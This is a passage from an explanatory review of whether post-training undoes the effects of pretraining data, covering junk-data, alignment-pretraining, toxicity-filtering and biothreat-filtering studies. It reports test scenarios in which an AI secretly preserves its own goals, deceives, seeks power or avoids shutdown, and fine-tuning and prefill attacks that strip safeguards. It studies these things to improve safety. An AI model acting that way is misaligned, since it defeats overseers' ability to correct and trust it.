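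On RULER, SFT closed more than half of the gap. Xing and colleagues suggest that RULER mainly tests instruction following and information retrieval, which SFT restores, whereas ARC depends more on reasoning. A ceiling effect also contributes to the difference between the two benchmarks. The control model scored 80.66 on RULER before SFT and could gain at most 19 points, while the junk model could gain up to 70. The narrower gap on RULER is therefore weaker evidence that SFT repaired the junk model.

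The same calculation would work with RLHF in place of SFT. It requires four scores, but many studies report only two, usually one model's scores before and after post-training.

### Attempts at repair

Xing and colleagues then tried to restore the Llama model that had trained only on engagement junk, at first without further training. Many of its wrong answers on ARC-Challenge contained no reasoning, so they had the model criticise and revise its own answers. It skipped fewer steps but made more errors overall. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the criticism instead, the model's rate of skipped reasoning returned to about normal after six rounds, but some of the reasoning now came from GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model.

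Next they increased the SFT from 5,000 to 50,000 Alpaca examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. They also tried training the model on up to 2.4 million tokens of clean C4 text before SFT. The extra SFT helped more than the clean text, but neither brought the model back to its original level. The best repaired models still scored 17.3 points below the original on ARC-Challenge with reasoning and 9 points below it on RULER. Their risk score on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, was 17.4 points higher than the original's.

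None of these repairs used RLHF, DPO or RLVR. The study used the preference dataset HH-RLHF only as a source of provocative test prompts. This omission matters because preference training or RLVR could directly target the habit of skipping reasoning, by rewarding answers that work through the problem or reach the right result. The failure of self-criticism suggests that the model had lost more than the habit of reasoning aloud, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning would also fail.

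The order of training also limits the conclusion. The models were trained on the junk in concentrated form after their original post-training, and the SFT that followed was light. The experiment therefore shows that a modest amount of SFT can leave recent damage in place. A base model trained on the same posts among trillions of other tokens, then given full post-training, might show no effect.

### Pretraining on accounts of good and bad AI

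Tice and colleagues tested a different kind of bad data, text in which AI systems misbehave. Such text may be accurate and well written, but a model trained to act as an AI assistant might imitate the AI systems it has read about.

They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each pretrained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained on another 50 billion:

- The unfiltered model had the web text as it was.
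- For the filtered model, a list of banned terms removed most documents about AI, 9.3% of the pretraining data. Repeats of the remaining documents filled the space.
- The misaligned-data model had the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI takes a harmful or deceptive action.
- The aligned-data model had the unfiltered text plus a similar amount of synthetic documents in which an AI faces such a choice and acts well.

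The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model has to design its successor and can either pass on its developers' goals or secretly preserve its own. Tice and colleagues called the second choice misaligned. To reduce the effects of wording, they asked every question in four formats and with both answer orders.

All four models then went through the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on more than 250,000 preference pairs. The table shows the share of misaligned choices on the main set of 2,671 questions. The post-trained models received one of two system prompts, short instructions that come before the question.

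| Pretraining data | Base model | After SFT and DPO: "AI assistant" | After SFT and DPO: "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Misaligned examples added | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Aligned examples added | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |

The base models' prompt also identified them as an AI, so the middle column is the fairer comparison with them. There, SFT and DPO lowered the unfiltered model's rate by less than 4 points. Prompting the post-trained model to be helpful, honest and harmless lowered it by another 7.5 points, so most of the often-quoted drop from 45% to 34% came from the prompt.

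The effect of the pretraining data was still clear after post-training. Before post-training, the unfiltered model made misaligned choices 35.5 percentage points more often than the aligned-data model. Afterwards, the gap was 28.6 points with the plain prompt (19% smaller) and 24.2 points with the longer one (32% smaller).

However, this post-training was a weak attempt to remove the difference, because its safety examples mostly covered dangerous requests and toxic language, while the questions were about deception, power-seeking and avoiding shutdown. Tice and colleagues think this mismatch is probably why the aligned-data model got slightly worse. With the longer prompt, the general-purpose Olmo 3 7B made misaligned choices 13.3% of the time, compared with 7.7% for its predecessor, OLMo 2 7B. These models differ from the experimental ones in too many ways for a controlled comparison, but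 a model evidently doesn't need pretraining on the synthetic documents to have a low rate.

On a personality questionnaire, post-training removed most of the differences in traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. So how much the quality of the pretraining data still shows depends on the test.

### Why the misaligned examples seemed to help

The model trained on text about misbehaving AI was the worst of the four before post-training and the second best after it. The same reversal occurred on another 1,503 questions for which Tice and colleagues had generated no documents. With the longer prompt, this model chose the bad action on 14.5% of those questions, compared with 31.3% for the unfiltered model.

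Seeing many examples of a behaviour early in training may make it easier for post-training to target. A 2025 study by Li and colleagues, which added 4chan posts to pretraining data, supports a similar idea for toxic language. A model may be easier to steer away from bad conduct if its internal representation of that conduct is clear rather than vague.

Exposure to misaligned documents can't be the whole reason the behaviour was easier to remove, because the timing of the documents changed the result. Tice and colleagues also trained versions that were given the misaligned documents only in midtraining, or only in a final billion tokens of extra pretraining. As base models, these made misaligned choices 67.2% and 73.5% of the time. After the same SFT and DPO, with the longer prompt, their rates were 42.3% and 42.6%, compared with 33.5% for the unfiltered model.

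The model trained on misaligned documents throughout became markedly less misaligned early in midtraining, even though it was still receiving them at the same rate. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. They trained each model only once, at a cost of about $35,000, so they couldn't measure how much the results would vary between runs.

Bad examples near the end of pretraining left a visible effect after SFT and DPO, which is the more straightforward evidence on whether post-training cleans up bad data. Spreading bad examples throughout pretraining also left a visible effect, but in the opposite direction.

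### Filtering compared with adding good examples

Filtering lowered the base model's rate of misaligned choices from 44.7% to 30.9%. Adding aligned documents to unfiltered text lowered it to 9.2%, and doing both lowered it to 4.2%. After post-training, with the longer prompt, the rate was 7.3% for the model with both and 9.3% for the model with only the added documents, so filtering contributed little once the aligned documents were in place.

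Adding the aligned documents only in the last billion tokens of unfiltered training worked about as well as including them throughout, with a rate of 9.4% after post-training. When the documents were added late, filtering gave a worse result, 12.4%. A developer could therefore add such documents to an existing base model without repeating the pretraining. For models trained on unfiltered text, adding the documents reduced general ability modestly, by an average of 2 to 4 points across seven benchmarks.

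Tice and colleagues deliberately made the filter crude so that it would catch every one of 230 known examples of negative writing about AI or similar beings, even though it also removed much harmless text. It removed any page that mentioned OpenAI or large language models. A more precise filter might have done better, or at least kept more of the useful data.

The comparison also favours the added documents, because they closely matched the test. For each question in the main set, Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI met a similar situation and acted well. The filter was not matched to individual questions in this way. On the questions without matching documents, the base model's rate still fell from 39.6% to 5.9%, so the effect went beyond memorised scenarios. But both sets of questions came from the same language model, used the same format, and covered the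 same kinds of risk.

Tice and colleagues also tried two other kinds of documents about good AI: classic fiction rewritten to include a kind and dependable AI companion, and stories about a virtuous character whose name was a special token. Both did much worse than the documents based on test scenarios, but Tice and colleagues acknowledge that this may be mainly because those documents resembled the test.

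The models also only chose between two actions, each labelled with a letter. They were too small for realistic tasks in which they could use tools or carry out a plan, so the results don't show how they would act in such tasks.

### What happens with more training

Tice and colleagues continued training their post-trained models on about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, none of it about alignment. Afterward, the models showed the base models' tendencies about as often as they had at the end of post-training. If post-training had only covered up those tendencies, the extra training might have brought them back, as the elasticity theory of Ji and colleagues predicts.

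The aligned documents did not, however, consistently protect the models against harmful fine-tuning. All four became broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) found in a smaller experiment that ordinary SFT could erase the advantage gained from documents used earlier in training. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on a few thousand synthetic documents that associated AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a 26-question test of moral reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on question-and-answer pairs with similar content. The advantage disappeared after SFT on 5,000 unrelated examples.

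This appears to be the opposite of the junk experiment's result, where a similar amount of SFT on a similar model did not close the ARC gap. But Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained only a small set of added weights, while Xing and colleagues changed the whole network. The two experiments also studied different effects. A few thousand ordinary answers may easily displace a new attitude, whereas a model has to relearn a lost skill.

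The most demanding test so far is *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), set in an invented shipping world where an AI dispatcher assigns trading crews to runs, either by the rules of a charter or by the lowest cost. The researchers trained models with up to 110 billion weights on synthetic documents about one kind of dispatcher or the other, then gave them general SFT. A last round of SFT used 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the lowest cost led to the same choice, so the examples didn't show which motive was right.

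When the two motives later conflicted, the models' choices depended on the documents they had trained on earlier. The largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had trained on documents about charter-following dispatchers, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if the documents were about cost-cutting ones. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 post-training examples, or 2%, with assignments that clearly favoured the opposite motive. Despite the 190 million tokens of earlier training, charter-following fell from 90% to 13%, and cost-cutting from 92% to 46%.

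Even so, the model could still describe the charter it now mostly ignored, and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. Its earlier training still showed in what it knew and said, but no longer in most of its choices, so a test that used only conversation would have missed the change.

These results help explain why the effect of the pretraining data remained so visible in *Alignment Pretraining*. The SFT and DPO data there contained little about the situations in the test, so the models relied on what they had learned in pretraining. Post-training that addressed those situations directly might have removed much more of the difference. Baines and colleagues worked mainly with one invented task and usually trained each version once, which is too little evidence to treat the 2% figure as a general threshold.

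They also replaced the last round of SFT with GRPO, using a different model with 26 billion weights and, again, assignments that fitted both motives. After SFT, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points over a control model. After GRPO without written reasoning, the gain was only 8 points, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew. When the model reasoned before answering, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

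Evidence from the large laboratories is mixed. Baines and colleagues cite two studies. In one, published by Korbak, Raymond and colleagues at OpenAI in March 2026, the effects of similar documents tended to disappear during post-training for reasoning. In the other, published by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic two months later, such effects could persist through reinforcement learning. Of all these experiments, Brazilek and Tidmarsh's came closest to testing RLHF. They remark that adding a stage of reinforcement learning from an AI's preferences did not affect their results.

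## Is it better to filter the data before training or correct the model afterwards?

If the effects of pretraining data can survive post-training, developers have a reason to delete bad text before training. But deletion has drawbacks, and some experiments suggest that a model learns to avoid producing bad text more easily if it was pretrained on some.

### The case for each strategy

Jeff Wu's 2021 essay *Filtering vs finetuning* sets out both strategies, using racist text as its example. Filtering is easier, and if a developer removes racist documents, the model may never learn to write racist material. But a user can still ask the filtered model for an essay defending a racist claim, and the model may be able to write one by generalising from other essays and similar claims. Filtering also doesn't specify how the model should respond to such a request.

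Wu, whose job included fine-tuning, preferred to keep the racist text and treat pretraining as the stage where a model gains knowledge. Fine-tuning would then teach the model how to behave, for example to argue against the racist claim. He compared this to teaching a child about racism and how to combat it, instead of sheltering the child from it. The approach requires good training examples, human labour and difficult decisions about what the model should do.

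Wu expected fine-tuning to gain the advantage over time because better models would generalise to racist essays without having seen similar ones and would need fewer examples to learn the desired behaviour. The essay contains no experiments, and Wu had no strong opinion about what developers should do with the models of the time.

The argument for filtering is that later correction is easy to undo. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that a few hundred steps of further fine-tuning, or fewer, can undo existing post-training safeguards. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Knowledge that filtering kept a model from learning should be much harder to bring out than knowledge that post-training has suppressed.

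Meta combined filtering with later correction in Llama 2. It removed data from certain websites that held a lot of personal information about private individuals, and gave the most factual sources extra weight to increase the model's knowledge and reduce false statements. But it left toxic text in the corpus, and only later training made the chat model polite.

### What toxicity filters cost

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) measured the drawbacks of filtering by pretraining 28 models, changing one property of the data at a time. Each model had 1.5 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The study measured toxicity with the Perspective API, a public classifier that scores text from 0 to 1 for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity groups. Text that scores above a chosen cutoff is removed, so a lower cutoff removes more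 text.

The table shows how filters on the C4 web pages changed the average score on a large set of question-answering tests. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned the models before testing them, so these differences remained after SFT.

| Filter | Text kept | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 removed | 98% | +0.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.7 removed | 86% | −1.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.5 removed | 76% | −2.0 |
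| Toxicity above 0.3 removed | 61% | −2.7 |
| Least toxic text removed | 92% | +1.7 |
| Low-quality text removed | 73% | +1.2 |

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that having less text may explain some of the loss. That can't be the whole explanation, because a quality filter that kept 73% of the text raised the score, while a toxicity filter that kept 76% lowered it. Quality here means resemblance to Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites.

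Toxicity and low quality turned out to be different properties. Documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than documents with low toxicity scores. In the Pile, a collection that includes books, the books had the most profane and sexual content but were also among the best-written text. A toxicity filter there would remove some novels along with insulting replies.

The models whose training data was filtered most heavily for toxicity produced the least toxic text, but were the worst at recognising it when fine-tuned for that task. The best at recognising it, on every dataset, was the model trained on data from which the *least* toxic text had been removed. Filtering out toxic text is therefore a drawback for anyone who wants to use a language model to moderate a forum. Quality filters made the models better at recognising toxic text, but also more likely to write it.

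### Scoring the text instead of deleting it

A developer can also keep the bad text and change how the model learns from it. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested this on models with 124 million weights, each trained on 3.3 billion tokens. The three separate goals were to avoid toxic language, to avoid personal information such as email addresses, and to follow the standard style guide for Python code.

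"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" compared ordinary pretraining with five ways of using automatic scores for the training data. An automatic scorer graded every sentence or line of code. The toxicity scorer had learned from labelled online comments, but the code scorer only counted violations of a style guide, so "human preferences" in the title is a loose description.

| Method | Treatment of a low-scoring sentence |
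|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | The model learns it like any other |
| Filtering | The whole document is dropped if its average score is too low |
| Conditional training | A marker meaning "bad" goes in front of it |
| Unlikelihood training | Training makes its tokens less probable |
| Reward-weighted regression | It counts for less, in proportion to $e^{R/\beta}$ for a score of $R$ |
| Advantage-weighted regression | As above, after subtracting the score the model expected |

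Reward-weighted regression uses the same exponential as the ideal RLHF solution, but applies it to sentences from the corpus instead of the model's own answers. Bad sentences get low but positive weights, so the model still trains on them. That may be one reason neither regression method reduced bad output much.

Conditional training worked best overall. It puts a "good" marker in front of each sentence whose score reaches a cutoff and a "bad" marker in front of the rest. The model then learns by ordinary next-token prediction which kind of sentence follows each marker. When people use the model, the developer supplies the "good" marker at the start.

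Suppose that 30 of every 100 replies to router questions in the corpus are insults, and that the scorer marks 28 of them "bad". The "good" marker then precedes 70 civil replies and 2 insults. An ordinary model that copied the corpus perfectly would insult people 30% of the time, while the conditional model, given the "good" marker, would do so about 3% of the time. Because the insults stay in the training data, the conditional model could still learn about routers from them, but anyone could also get insults from it by supplying the "bad" marker.

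In the experiments, the average toxicity score of the model's unprompted text fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with conditional training. Conditional training roughly matched ordinary pretraining on language tests but was worse at writing working code. Filtering also performed well and produced the cleanest code style. For personal information and code, however, its output differed more from a much stronger model's than the output of any other method did, which Korbak, Shi and colleagues treat as a sign of lost ability.

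The researchers then took ordinary models that had seen 50% or 90% of the data and fine-tuned them on the remainder using the scores. Models trained with scores from the beginning did better on all three goals. For personal information, the average rate of violations was 0.0013 with scores throughout, 0.0018 with scores for the second half and 0.0023 with scores for the last tenth. The model trained with scores throughout was also more resistant when another language model wrote prompts to provoke it. After ten rounds of these attacks, it did as badly as the fine-tuned model did after one.

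Even the last tenth of training is a far larger share than fine-tuning normally gets, which favored later correction in this comparison. But later correction was also at a disadvantage because the fine-tuning was supervised and used the same kind of raw documents as pretraining, without demonstrations of good answers or comparisons between answers. Korbak, Shi and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because it performed worse than supervised fine-tuning. The experiment therefore supports using such scores early, but it doesn't compare that approach with a well-tuned RLHF stage.

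### Adding 4chan posts on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further and added toxic text to a clean corpus. They started from the finding that DPO bypasses a model's toxic components without removing them. They reasoned that if post-training can't remove the concept of toxicity, a model with a clearer version of it might be easier to control.

Their theory concerns features, the properties of text that a network represents as directions in its internal state. A network usually has more features than dimensions, so the directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define a feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature:

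$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Each $v$ is a direction of length 1, so the overlap ranges from 0 for perpendicular directions to 1 for identical or opposite ones. If the directions for toxicity and medical vocabulary overlap by 0.8, moving the internal state one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along the medical vocabulary direction.

To test how data affects overlap between features, researchers trained a tiny network on artificial sequences from three generators, with 12 features in total. The network's internal state had only four dimensions, so at least one pair of features had to overlap by 0.43 or more. The typical overlap was about 0.8. When one generator contributed little data, its features overlapped more than the rest. As its share of the data grew, their overlap fell towards the average. By analogy, a model trained on almost no toxic text should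 represent toxicity in a way that overlaps more with other concepts.

The main experiment used Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. Li and colleagues kept the amount of C4 text constant and varied the amount of text added from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content, from 0% to 25% of the total. They trained the model on each mixture twice, with different random seeds.

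Li and colleagues then used simple classifiers to recognise toxic statements from the activity of individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The classifiers were on average only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one, but the model with 4chan text had more heads where accuracy was especially high. This matters for activation steering, which shifts the activity of selected heads away from toxicity while the model is writing, without changing its weights. Li and colleagues steered the 30 heads with the highest accuracy, at three strengths.

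The next table compares the clean model with the one trained with 10% 4chan text. The Perspective API scored toxicity from 0 to 100. The prompts come from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished passages. The last columns give the prediction loss on ordinary web text, and a higher loss means more damage to the model's general ability.

| Correction | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicity: clean | RealToxicity: 10% 4chan | Loss: clean | Loss: 10% 4chan |
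|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respect | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| SFT | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
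| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without correction, adding 4chan text to the training data made the model more toxic on both ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. After every kind of correction, the model trained with 4chan text was less toxic than the one trained without it. The difference after SFT was small, under 2 points on ToxiGen, but after DPO it was more than 11 points on ToxiGen and 16 on RealToxicityPrompts. The benefit was largest when 4chan text made up around 10% to 15% of the training data, and declined above that.

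Part of the 4chan model's advantage after steering comes from steering damaging it more. Strong steering raised its loss to 3.23, but raised the clean model's loss only to 2.88. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the clean model, because their losses are similar. The 4chan model is then still much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82), but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33). Weak steering offers a better tradeoff, giving the 4chan model about the same RealToxicityPrompts score as medium steering gave the clean model, with less damage.

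The DPO result is the most relevant to preference training, since it came with almost no extra loss. However, neither the SFT nor the DPO data was chosen for its effect on toxicity. DPO on the clean model barely reduced toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, so the comparison may not apply well to a developer who trains directly against insults.

The evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker. Li and colleagues automatically searched for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. This difference of 15 requests could be due to chance. Without steering, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time on both models.

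The experiment held the clean text constant, so no model lost any good data. But the 4chan models also trained on more text in total, and no control model received extra posts from a polite forum. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of toxicity from the effects of more text and more informal writing. The models were also small, and none went through RLHF.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge

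O'Brien and colleagues reached the opposite practical conclusion about a different kind of text. They wanted a model without knowledge related to biological weapons. For safety, they tested for that knowledge with questions about neighbouring subjects that are harmless in themselves, such as virology techniques.

*Deep Ignorance* tested filtering by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, including a midtraining stage. The filter checked each document against a list of terms related to biological threats and sent any document with at least two of them to a classifier. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted every document the list caught, between 8% and 9% of the total. A model trained on the remaining text scored close to chance on questions about biological threats when it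 had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and it lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the internal states a model forms when it processes harmful text. The two approaches worked about equally well on ordinary questions, but filtering held up better when the models were retrained. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models unchanged. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the relevant biology, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards could withstand.

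Filtered models could still use information in the prompt, and they answered well when it included a scientific abstract with the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination of them stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the missing knowledge with false biology, written by another language model and added during midtraining. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that the false documents still taught the models enough about the subject to guess well.

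### Teaching a model to check itself

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a perfectly safe corpus wouldn't be enough, because a model can infer harmful things from harmless ones. The researchers tested this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. A statement that a drug causes heart failure counts as safe, because patients need to know about side effects, but an answer to someone who asks which drug would cause heart failure counts as harmful.

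In one study, researchers removed all the harmful statements from the training data but kept the warnings about side effects. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model refused direct requests for harm. But when an attacker supplied the opening words of the reply, it gave a harmful answer up to 30.6% of the time, and after harmless fine-tuning the rate was 43.2%. The model had learned to use the warnings in reverse, working from a side effect to its cause. Deleting the warnings as well brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Rewriting the harmful statements as cautions also failed.

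Their alternative, Safety Reflection Pretraining, keeps the filtered text and inserts a short verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after every passage of up to about 100 words. An "unsafe" verdict also includes a category and a signal to stop writing. The model learns to produce these verdicts as part of ordinary text, and SFT reinforces this behavior. In conditional training, the marker instead comes before the text and guides what the model writes. In the artificial world, the verdicts reduced the two rates of harmful answers to 7.6% and 2.2%, with 75.0% accuracy on legitimate questions.

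The larger test used models with 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Li, Tang and colleagues compared the full method with a version that introduced the verdicts only during SFT. The model trained with the full method recognised 91.2% of unsafe answers and the SFT-only model 80.4%, though the full-method model raised slightly more false alarms. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the SFT-only model soon stopped flagging unsafe answers, while the full-method model mostly continued to do so.

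This protection depended on the developer keeping control of the model. In the fine-tuning tests, the developer mixed about 30 safety examples into the attacker's data and started each reply with the signal for a verdict. Without those two measures, the rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning on harmful examples rose from 7% to 79.5%. An attacker who has the weights can leave the measures out.

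### Which kinds of bad data can later training correct?

O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering seems to work for biology but not for toxicity. Rudeness and a willingness to help with harmful requests are tendencies that a model can show without precise knowledge, whereas scientific facts are precise and appear in a small share of documents, so a filter can keep them out. They present this as speculation, but they also tested models that another group had trained on text filtered for harmful content, and those models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones.

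Filtering failed in the artificial drug world even though the harmful item was knowledge, because the remaining text implied it. A filter can therefore keep out a fact only if the model can't work it out from what is left. This supports Wu's expectation that filtering will become less effective as models generalise better. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were weak for their size, so their resistance may not carry over to more capable ones.

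Correcting a model after pretraining has been shown to reduce offensive output in ordinary use. DPO reduced toxic output in the 4chan experiment, and the Llama 2 chat models produced almost no toxic output on ToxiGen after SFT and RLHF. The corrected model can still produce offensive text, so correction is often enough for a chatbot but not for a model that strangers can retrain.

The evidence favours filtering out trivial content before training. In the "Brain Rot" experiment on social media posts, SFT did not restore the lost reasoning ability, though nobody tried preference training. In the study by Longpre and colleagues, the gains from quality filtering also persisted after fine-tuning, but that filter removed text unlike Wikipedia and books, which is not the same as removing trivial text.

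False claims are the least studied of these. Korbak, Shi and colleagues mention falsehoods as a reason for their work but didn't test them. The closest evidence concerns outdated text. Longpre and colleagues trained models on web pages collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022, then fine-tuned them on news, Twitter and science tasks from particular years. A mismatch between the pretraining year and the test year lowered performance even when the fine-tuning data came from the right year. The loss averaged only about 0.4 points per year of mismatch and reflects changes in language as well as facts, but it suggests that SFT doesn't fully replace what a model learned from old text.

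For dangerous knowledge, correcting the model afterwards works, though imperfectly, as long as the developer controls the weights and attackers can only send prompts. Once the weights are public, only filtering has held up for long, and its protection is also limited. An attacker who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can easily run thousands more. O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to find it harder to get suitable training text, since the biology collection and test questions used in the study belong to a set that cost more than $200,000 to produce.

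## How do human preferences reach the other stages of training?

RLHF happens after pretraining, so it can't change the pretraining of the same model. Preferences can still influence the earlier stages of the next model, because developers can reuse what preference training produces: reward models, chat models that can judge text, and the text those chat models write. Pretraining can also influence RLHF when developers include pretraining text in it.

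### Pretraining text inside RLHF

To limit the alignment tax in InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues added a term for pretraining text to the usual objective:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

The new term rewards the model for giving high probability to passages $z$ from GPT-3's training data. OpenAI set $\gamma$ to 27.8 and used eight passages for each of the 256,000 answers the model wrote, or about 2 million passages in total. Adding them doubled the training time. They were still only a small sample of the pretraining corpus, since OpenAI said its post-training used less than 2% of the compute and data that pretraining had used.

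The table shows results for the largest model, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translation from French | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The added text recovered the whole loss on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation. It barely changed how the contractors rated the model's answers.

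A stronger KL penalty did not work as a substitute for the pretraining term. On the smallest model, Ouyang and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. The reward fell sharply, and the reading scores still didn't fully recover. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to the model's answers to customer prompts, while the pretraining term acts directly on other kinds of text.

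Reusing pretraining text during RLHF also lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The smallest GPT-3 model gave true answers 31% of the time before RLHF, 55% after RLHF alone, and 30% after RLHF with pretraining text. In the largest model, adding the text lowered the rate only slightly, from 76% to 71%. Ouyang and colleagues suggested filtering the reused text, which would combine RLHF with the kind of cleaning that normally comes before pretraining.

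### Reward models and judges as filters

A reward model can score any answer, including one that a developer is considering as training data. The survey *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists selecting instruction data among the uses of reward models. Rejection sampling uses the scores to select from answers that the language model has just written.

Meta used rejection sampling on a large scale to build fine-tuning data for Llama 3, whose preference stage used DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that answers selected by rejection sampling made up 18.8% of the fine-tuning data for languages other than English, and human-written examples only 2.4%. The rest came from existing language datasets and translated reasoning problems. For mathematics, Meta used reward models to discard solutions with wrong intermediate steps. Those models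 score correctness, so this filter reflects little of what people like or dislike in an answer.

Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 to score programming examples, with one point for correct code and one for good style, and kept only examples with both points. Benchmark results then fell, mainly because the filter had removed a disproportionate number of hard problems. Meta fixed this by revising the answers to the hardest problems until they passed. A filter meant to select good answers can thus also change which questions a model learns from.

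The stages also overlapped. While the main Llama 3 pretraining run was still going, Meta took a copy of the model, trained it further on mostly non-English text and put it through post-training. Annotators then used this copy to produce better data for the final model's post-training.

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an open recipe that Amazon used to post-train a public base model with 106 billion weights. The SFT data consists of 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets, with no new human annotation. Amazon converted the examples to one format, checked them with fixed rules and removed overlaps with test questions. None of these steps uses a reward model to score the answers, although the publishers of the datasets may have used one.

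Human preferences enter this recipe mainly through the models that wrote the answers. Several of the datasets contain text by DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GPT-OSS and other post-trained models, so Amazon's model imitates answers already shaped by other companies' training. It is unclear how much of that influence reflects human preferences, because developers also train reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 with rewards based on automatic checks.

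RLHF is the last of the eight training stages in *Rufus-Air*. Chang and colleagues put it last because a model can exploit a preference score more easily than a test of whether code runs, and a late stage gives the model less time to do so. RLHF raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%.

### Text written by post-trained models

When RLHF began, only people could write and judge answers well enough for training. Lambert writes in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, that this changed with models of about GPT-4's ability. He thinks model-written answers have largely replaced human ones in SFT, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems.

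The amounts have grown quickly. By his estimates, the Alpaca dataset of 2023 had about 10 million tokens, Tülu 3's dataset of 2024 had about 500 million, and OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 collection of reasoning examples, had about 10 billion. The SFT data for *Rufus-Air* has 27 billion tokens that count towards the training loss, though Chang and colleagues don't say what share of them models wrote. Meta used more than 2.7 million synthetic programming examples for Llama 3's SFT.

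Such text also enters before post-training. About 14 billion of Olmo 3's 100 billion midtraining tokens were worked reasoning and instructions with answers. If Lambert is right about who now writes this kind of material, much of it probably came from models, but the 14 billion figure includes all text of this type, whoever wrote it. Synthetic documents also made up about 1% of the pretraining data for the models that Tice and colleagues trained on accounts of good or bad AI.

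There is less evidence about closed laboratories. Lambert writes that the leading models need synthetic data to reach their best performance. He also describes laboratories that train a large model mainly for internal use and have it produce data for other models. Lambert is an expert but an outsider, and he gives no amounts. He adds that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, so the open recipes are not good evidence that these companies have stopped hiring annotators.

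### Post-trained models as editors during pretraining

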